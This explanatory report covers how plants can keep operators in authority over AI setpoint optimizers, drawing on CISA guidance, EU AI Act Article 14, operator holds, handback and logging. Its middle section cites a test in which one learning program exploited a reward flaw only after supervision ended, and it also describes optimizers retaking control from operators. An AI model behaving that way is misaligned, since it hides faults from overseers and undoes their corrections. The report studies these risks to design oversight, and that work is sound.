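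*OHP-RL* (2026) also recognizes that corrections may be poor, and uses them as reference signals that shape the program's updates instead of demonstrations to copy. The hotel system is more cautious still. Its nightly training penalizes the new version for moving away from the action of the version already in use, in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\text{new valve position} - \text{deployed version's position}}{10\ \text{points}}\right)^2$$

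A difference of 30 points is penalized nine times as heavily as one of 10. If Ali and colleagues had measured the difference from the recorded command, the program would have imitated whoever was in control, including operators. Their choice keeps the program from changing much overnight, which matters because operators need it to behave consistently from day to day. In a 60-day replay of the original design, which lacked these terms, the program drifted 49 to 90 points from the existing control.

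Operators sometimes override a system to test it or teach it rather than to correct it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who has a spare pump and ignores a warning to replace the current one, to find out whether the prediction is right. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), operators of industrial assembly robots may deliberately cause rare failures so that the robot learns to recover from them. A program that treated either action as a preferred choice would learn to ignore warnings or cause faults.

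Little of the evidence comes from process plants or buildings. According to *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of control-room operators, plants log manual interventions but rarely analyse them. *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) reports that a controller that learned occupants' preferences from their overrides was rarely overridden later, but the overrides were simulated. Simulated occupants presumably object whenever the temperature is wrong, whereas nobody in a real hotel watches 104 valves closely, so the absence of an override there is weak evidence that people approve.

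*OopsieRecover* (2026), another robotics system, records more about each intervention. It keeps the steps just before the takeover as evidence of the fault and the person's steps as the preferred way to continue. It also prompts for the type of correction. An operator hold with a recorded reason could supply much the same information, because the DCS or BMS already has the readings from the previous half hour.

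Engineers are probably the best first users of that information. In another of Langlois and Everitt's tests, programs could exploit a flaw in the reward, and a supervisor stopped any that did so in a rehearsal. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw and kept being stopped, while the evolution strategy avoided the flaw in the rehearsal and exploited it afterwards. Langlois and Everitt preferred Q-learning because its repeated attempts made the flaw obvious. An optimizer that keeps calculating 30 percent for the same damp room while a hold prevents it from acting gives engineers a similar signal. If operators give humidity as the reason for 9 of 12 holds in a month, engineers can add humidity to the reward and test the new version in shadow.

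## Who has final authority under official guidance and law

A hold protects an operator's setpoint only if the plant has settled who may place a hold. At Yokkaichi the operators could stop the AI, but some phoned to ask whether they were allowed to. Voluntary advice from security agencies in seven countries and the European Union's binding AI Act both address this kind of authority. Neither has a rule for disputed setpoints, so a plant has to work out what they imply.

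### Advice from the security agencies

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and seven partner agencies. Operational technology covers systems that control physical equipment, including the DCS and the BMS. The agencies hold that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the protection of people and property from the equipment. Four of their recommendations bear on contention:

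- Limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop.
- Set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs become unsafe or perform too badly.
- Include ways to bypass or replace the AI in safety procedures and incident plans.
- Log the AI's decisions under an identity distinct from those of users and other machines.

Keeping a human in the loop is hard on a five-minute cycle. The optimizer in the Trane trials sent 12 values per cycle, so an operator who approved each one would face 1,152 approvals in an eight-hour shift. Google's operators found this approach, called advisory mode, too laborious. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest a less demanding arrangement, in which a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers human involvement. On the refinery heater, the optimizer might freely adjust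 the setpoint within 3 °C of its value at the start of the shift and wait for approval to go further. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's announcement of the advice, mentions a human in the loop only for critical decisions, which fits this reading.

The thresholds deal with an optimizer that is failing, not with a disagreement between two safe values.

The agencies also prefer designs that push data out of the plant's control network without giving outside software permanent access to it. An advisory optimizer can work this way, but one that writes setpoints needs a connection back into the network. Big West's controller, which runs on a computer at the refinery, seems to fit this advice better than Google's 2018 system, which sent its values from the cloud.

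CISA and its partners state that following the document is voluntary. The document uses "operators" to mean organisations that run infrastructure, not control-room staff. The agencies advise negotiating contracts that give "the operator" control over switching AI features on and off. Such a contract protects a refinery against its software vendor, but the refinery still has to decide whether its control-room staff may switch the features on or off.

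Newer guidance doesn't fill the gap. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) describes advice from May 2026 on AI that plans and carries out tasks with little human intervention. Its recommendation to start with lower-risk tasks would also be sensible in a plant. But the Australian Signals Directorate, one of the agencies behind the guidance, says it is about using such systems in IT environments.

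### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act deals with human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text with the 2026 amendments. The company that supplies the system must provide it in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
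- interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

If an operator types 342 at 10:02 to reverse the heater optimizer's 10:00 output, and the optimizer writes 350 at 10:05, the override has lasted three minutes. That hardly meets Article 14's requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", so the more convincing reading is that the right to override would require something like an operator hold. On a literal reading, the 350 is a new output that the operator may reverse in turn, and this could continue all day without the plant breaking the rule.

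The effect of a stop button depends on what controls the equipment after the optimizer stops. The Trane trials had a fallback controller, but the two valves at Yokkaichi did not. If a controller like Yokkaichi's came under Article 14, its supplier would have to show that stopping it leaves the column in a safe state, or add a fallback controller.

Article 14 gives these abilities to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". A company could assign the role to a daytime engineer, and the article would then do little for the operator on the night shift. The law is more specific about some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 has no comparable rule for control rooms.

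### Which plant optimizers count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set three conditions for an optimizer to be high-risk because of its place in critical infrastructure. It must be a safety component. Its use must concern critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The government must also have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. The same optimizer could therefore be high-risk in one town's heating network but not in another's, if only the first network's operator has been designated.

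The safety condition probably excludes most learned optimizers. The draft leaves out systems that optimize efficiency or cost and don't themselves protect the infrastructure from physical harm. It also takes into account whether a separate backup system could prevent the harm. In the table below, the Commission's examples come from the draft and from *Critical Infrastructure*, its page of use cases, and the rest is inference.

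| AI system | Likely status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | High-risk | Commission's example |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on shutting down parts of a power grid | High-risk | Commission's example |
| Demand forecasts for grid optimization, with safety functions handled separately | Not high-risk | Commission's example |
| Cooling optimizer in a data centre with independent protection | Probably not high-risk | Inference |
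| Optimizer in a district heating network with independent protection | Probably not high-risk | Inference |
| Refinery heater optimizer | Outside this category, since oil refining isn't on the list | Inference |

An optimizer outside the infrastructure category could still be high-risk as part of a product that EU safety legislation covers.

The exclusion is less secure than the draft suggests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined "safety component" in July. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and a recital excludes systems meant solely for performance optimization. But a component also qualifies if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that this can include systems that seem unrelated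 to safety.

Suppose an optimizer for a heating network normally sets the water to 90 °C, but a bug makes it write a setpoint of 130 °C. If an independent limiter cuts the burners at 110 °C, the bug is a nuisance. Without the limiter, the bug could burst a pipe, and the optimizer would arguably be a safety component even though its only purpose is to save fuel. But under the Commission's draft guidelines, published two months before the Omnibus, an AI system in infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of six protective functions.

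The Commission's page of use cases includes an AI that adjusts traffic lights but leaves out one that only analyses traffic and doesn't directly trigger changes. It also leaves out an AI that forecasts grid imbalances because the link to harm is indirect, even though a malfunction could affect the grid's stability. An optimizer that writes setpoints resembles the traffic light AI more than the forecasting one, so a supplier shouldn't assume that marketing it as "optimization" decides whether it is included.

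The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation. A model that a supplier has sold before the relevant date stays exempt, even for new customers, until its design changes significantly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) adds that public authorities must bring existing systems into compliance by 2 August 2030, which matters for a city-owned water or heating utility. If an optimizer retrains every night, someone will have to decide when the accumulated design changes count as significant.

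### Should the operator always win?

Google's human override supersedes any action by the AI, and many plants would probably adopt the same principle if asked. Responsibility is a weaker argument for this principle than it looks. The operator answers for the equipment during the shift and can't do so without power over it, but the statement by CISA and its partners that humans are responsible for functional safety doesn't establish that the operator is the responsible human. The engineers who chose the heater's trip point are responsible too, and nobody would let an operator raise it over a disagreement about the optimizer's setpoint.

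The better argument for giving operators final authority is that they may know about a hot tube or a maintenance job that the optimizer can't allow for, however good its model is. The 2002 collision over southern Germany showed that a fixed rule also has value in itself, even if it sometimes favours the wrong party.

One objection to this principle is that operators make mistakes. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports one expert's warning that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't see how the system reached them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no evidence that such oversight works. Both concern AI in general, and a heater operator has better feedback than most people overseeing AI, since the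 outlet temperature responds within minutes.

There is little evidence from control rooms. The Trane chiller that looked wrong at 47 °F and the *Q-OIL* robot study both suggest that a well-meant override can be worse than the optimizer's choice, but neither includes measurements of operators at work. CISA and its partners warn that staff may misread AI outputs and act wrongly, and that relying on AI may erode their manual skills, but they give no rates. Plants seldom analyse their intervention logs, so there may be no reliable figure for the share of overrides that are justified.

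The principle can survive a high error rate, though. Suppose a needless override costs $c$ in lost profit and a justified one prevents damage worth $D$. If $p$ is the share of overrides that are justified, letting operators override pays when

$$pD > (1-p)\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{c + D}$$

With $c$ = €300 and $D$ = €20,000, the threshold is about 1.5 percent, so the rule would be worth having even if operators were wrong 98 times out of 100.

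That result holds only if a mistaken override costs just some profit, which is roughly true when an operator makes the heater cooler. But an operator who makes it hotter can damage the tube. If a mistake also costs €20,000, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and there is little case left for letting operators override the optimizer without limits.

### Safety system, operator, optimizer

The sensible arrangement is therefore an order of authority with a range for each party. On the heater, with invented ranges, it might look like this:

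| Rank | Party | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety system | Cuts off the fuel at 400 °C, whatever the setpoint |
| 2 | Operator | May enter any setpoint from 320 to 370 °C |
| 3 | Optimizer | May write from 335 to 360 °C when there is no operator hold |

If the operator enters 342 °C and the optimizer calculates 350 °C, the heater runs at 342 °C. Neither can set it to 380 °C. The operator has a wider range than the optimizer because the operator may know of a reason for an unusual value, such as 325 °C during a repair. If the operator hands back control at 325 °C, the software has to let the optimizer return to its own range in steps.

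The DCS should move an optimizer's out-of-range setpoint to the nearest limit, but it should refuse an operator's out-of-range entry and keep the old setpoint. Cutting the optimizer's 363 down to 360 does no harm. But if an operator means 342 and types 432, cutting the entry down to the limit of 370 would set the heater 20 degrees hotter than it was before.

These ranges apply only to setpoints. In manual mode the safety system still protects the heater, but the 370 °C limit no longer applies. Engineers who want a limit to apply in manual mode must also limit the valve position, which may stop the operator from taking a necessary action in an emergency.

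BACnet's named levels follow nearly the same order. Automatic life safety ranks above the operator, who is at level 8, and an optimizer could use level 14. The exception is level 1, manual life safety, which outranks automatic life safety. That could let a firefighter start a fan that the automatic system had stopped. Some designs therefore give final authority to a person with a specific emergency role.

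The ranges also need an owner, and plant engineers are the natural choice, though operators need a way to reach one at night. If the operator on shift can widen the optimizer's range, or the optimizer's vendor can change it remotely, the ranges in the table are only defaults.

### The hold, the handback and the log

The two texts leave different parts of this for the plant to specify:

| | Agencies' advice | Article 14 |
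|---|---|---|
| Operator hold | Not mentioned, though the agencies want written procedures for interventions | Not mentioned, but hard to do without if an override has to last |
| Handback | Thresholds for leaving AI control, none for returning to it | Not mentioned |
| Log | The AI's inputs and outputs, under its own identity | Not mentioned (Article 12 covers record-keeping) |

The largest omission in the guidance is handback, the return of a control loop from the operator to the optimizer. An optimizer could follow every recommendation on stopping and still retake a loop automatically after an outage, undoing an operator's change. A plant that wants to prevent this needs its own rule on who may return a loop to the optimizer and what value the optimizer starts from.

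The advice on logging is more concrete. If the optimizer writes through an operator's account or a shared gateway, the log can show its setpoint of 350 and the operator's 342 under one name, and no one can reconstruct the dispute. Giving the optimizer its own identity fixes that, and in BACnet the controller may also record the source of each command. The record also needs the operator's entries and the reasons for them, because a log of the AI's decisions covers only one side.

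Commenting on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* in a European Commission discussion forum, one user argues that Article 14 assumes there is a period in which a person can still intervene, and that a record of an override doesn't prove the period was still open. Suppose the tube passed its design temperature at 09:50 and the operator entered 342 at 10:02. A log that contains only the override looks like successful oversight. To tell whether the override came in time, an investigator would need the tube temperatures from before 10:02 and a record of what the operator's screen was showing.
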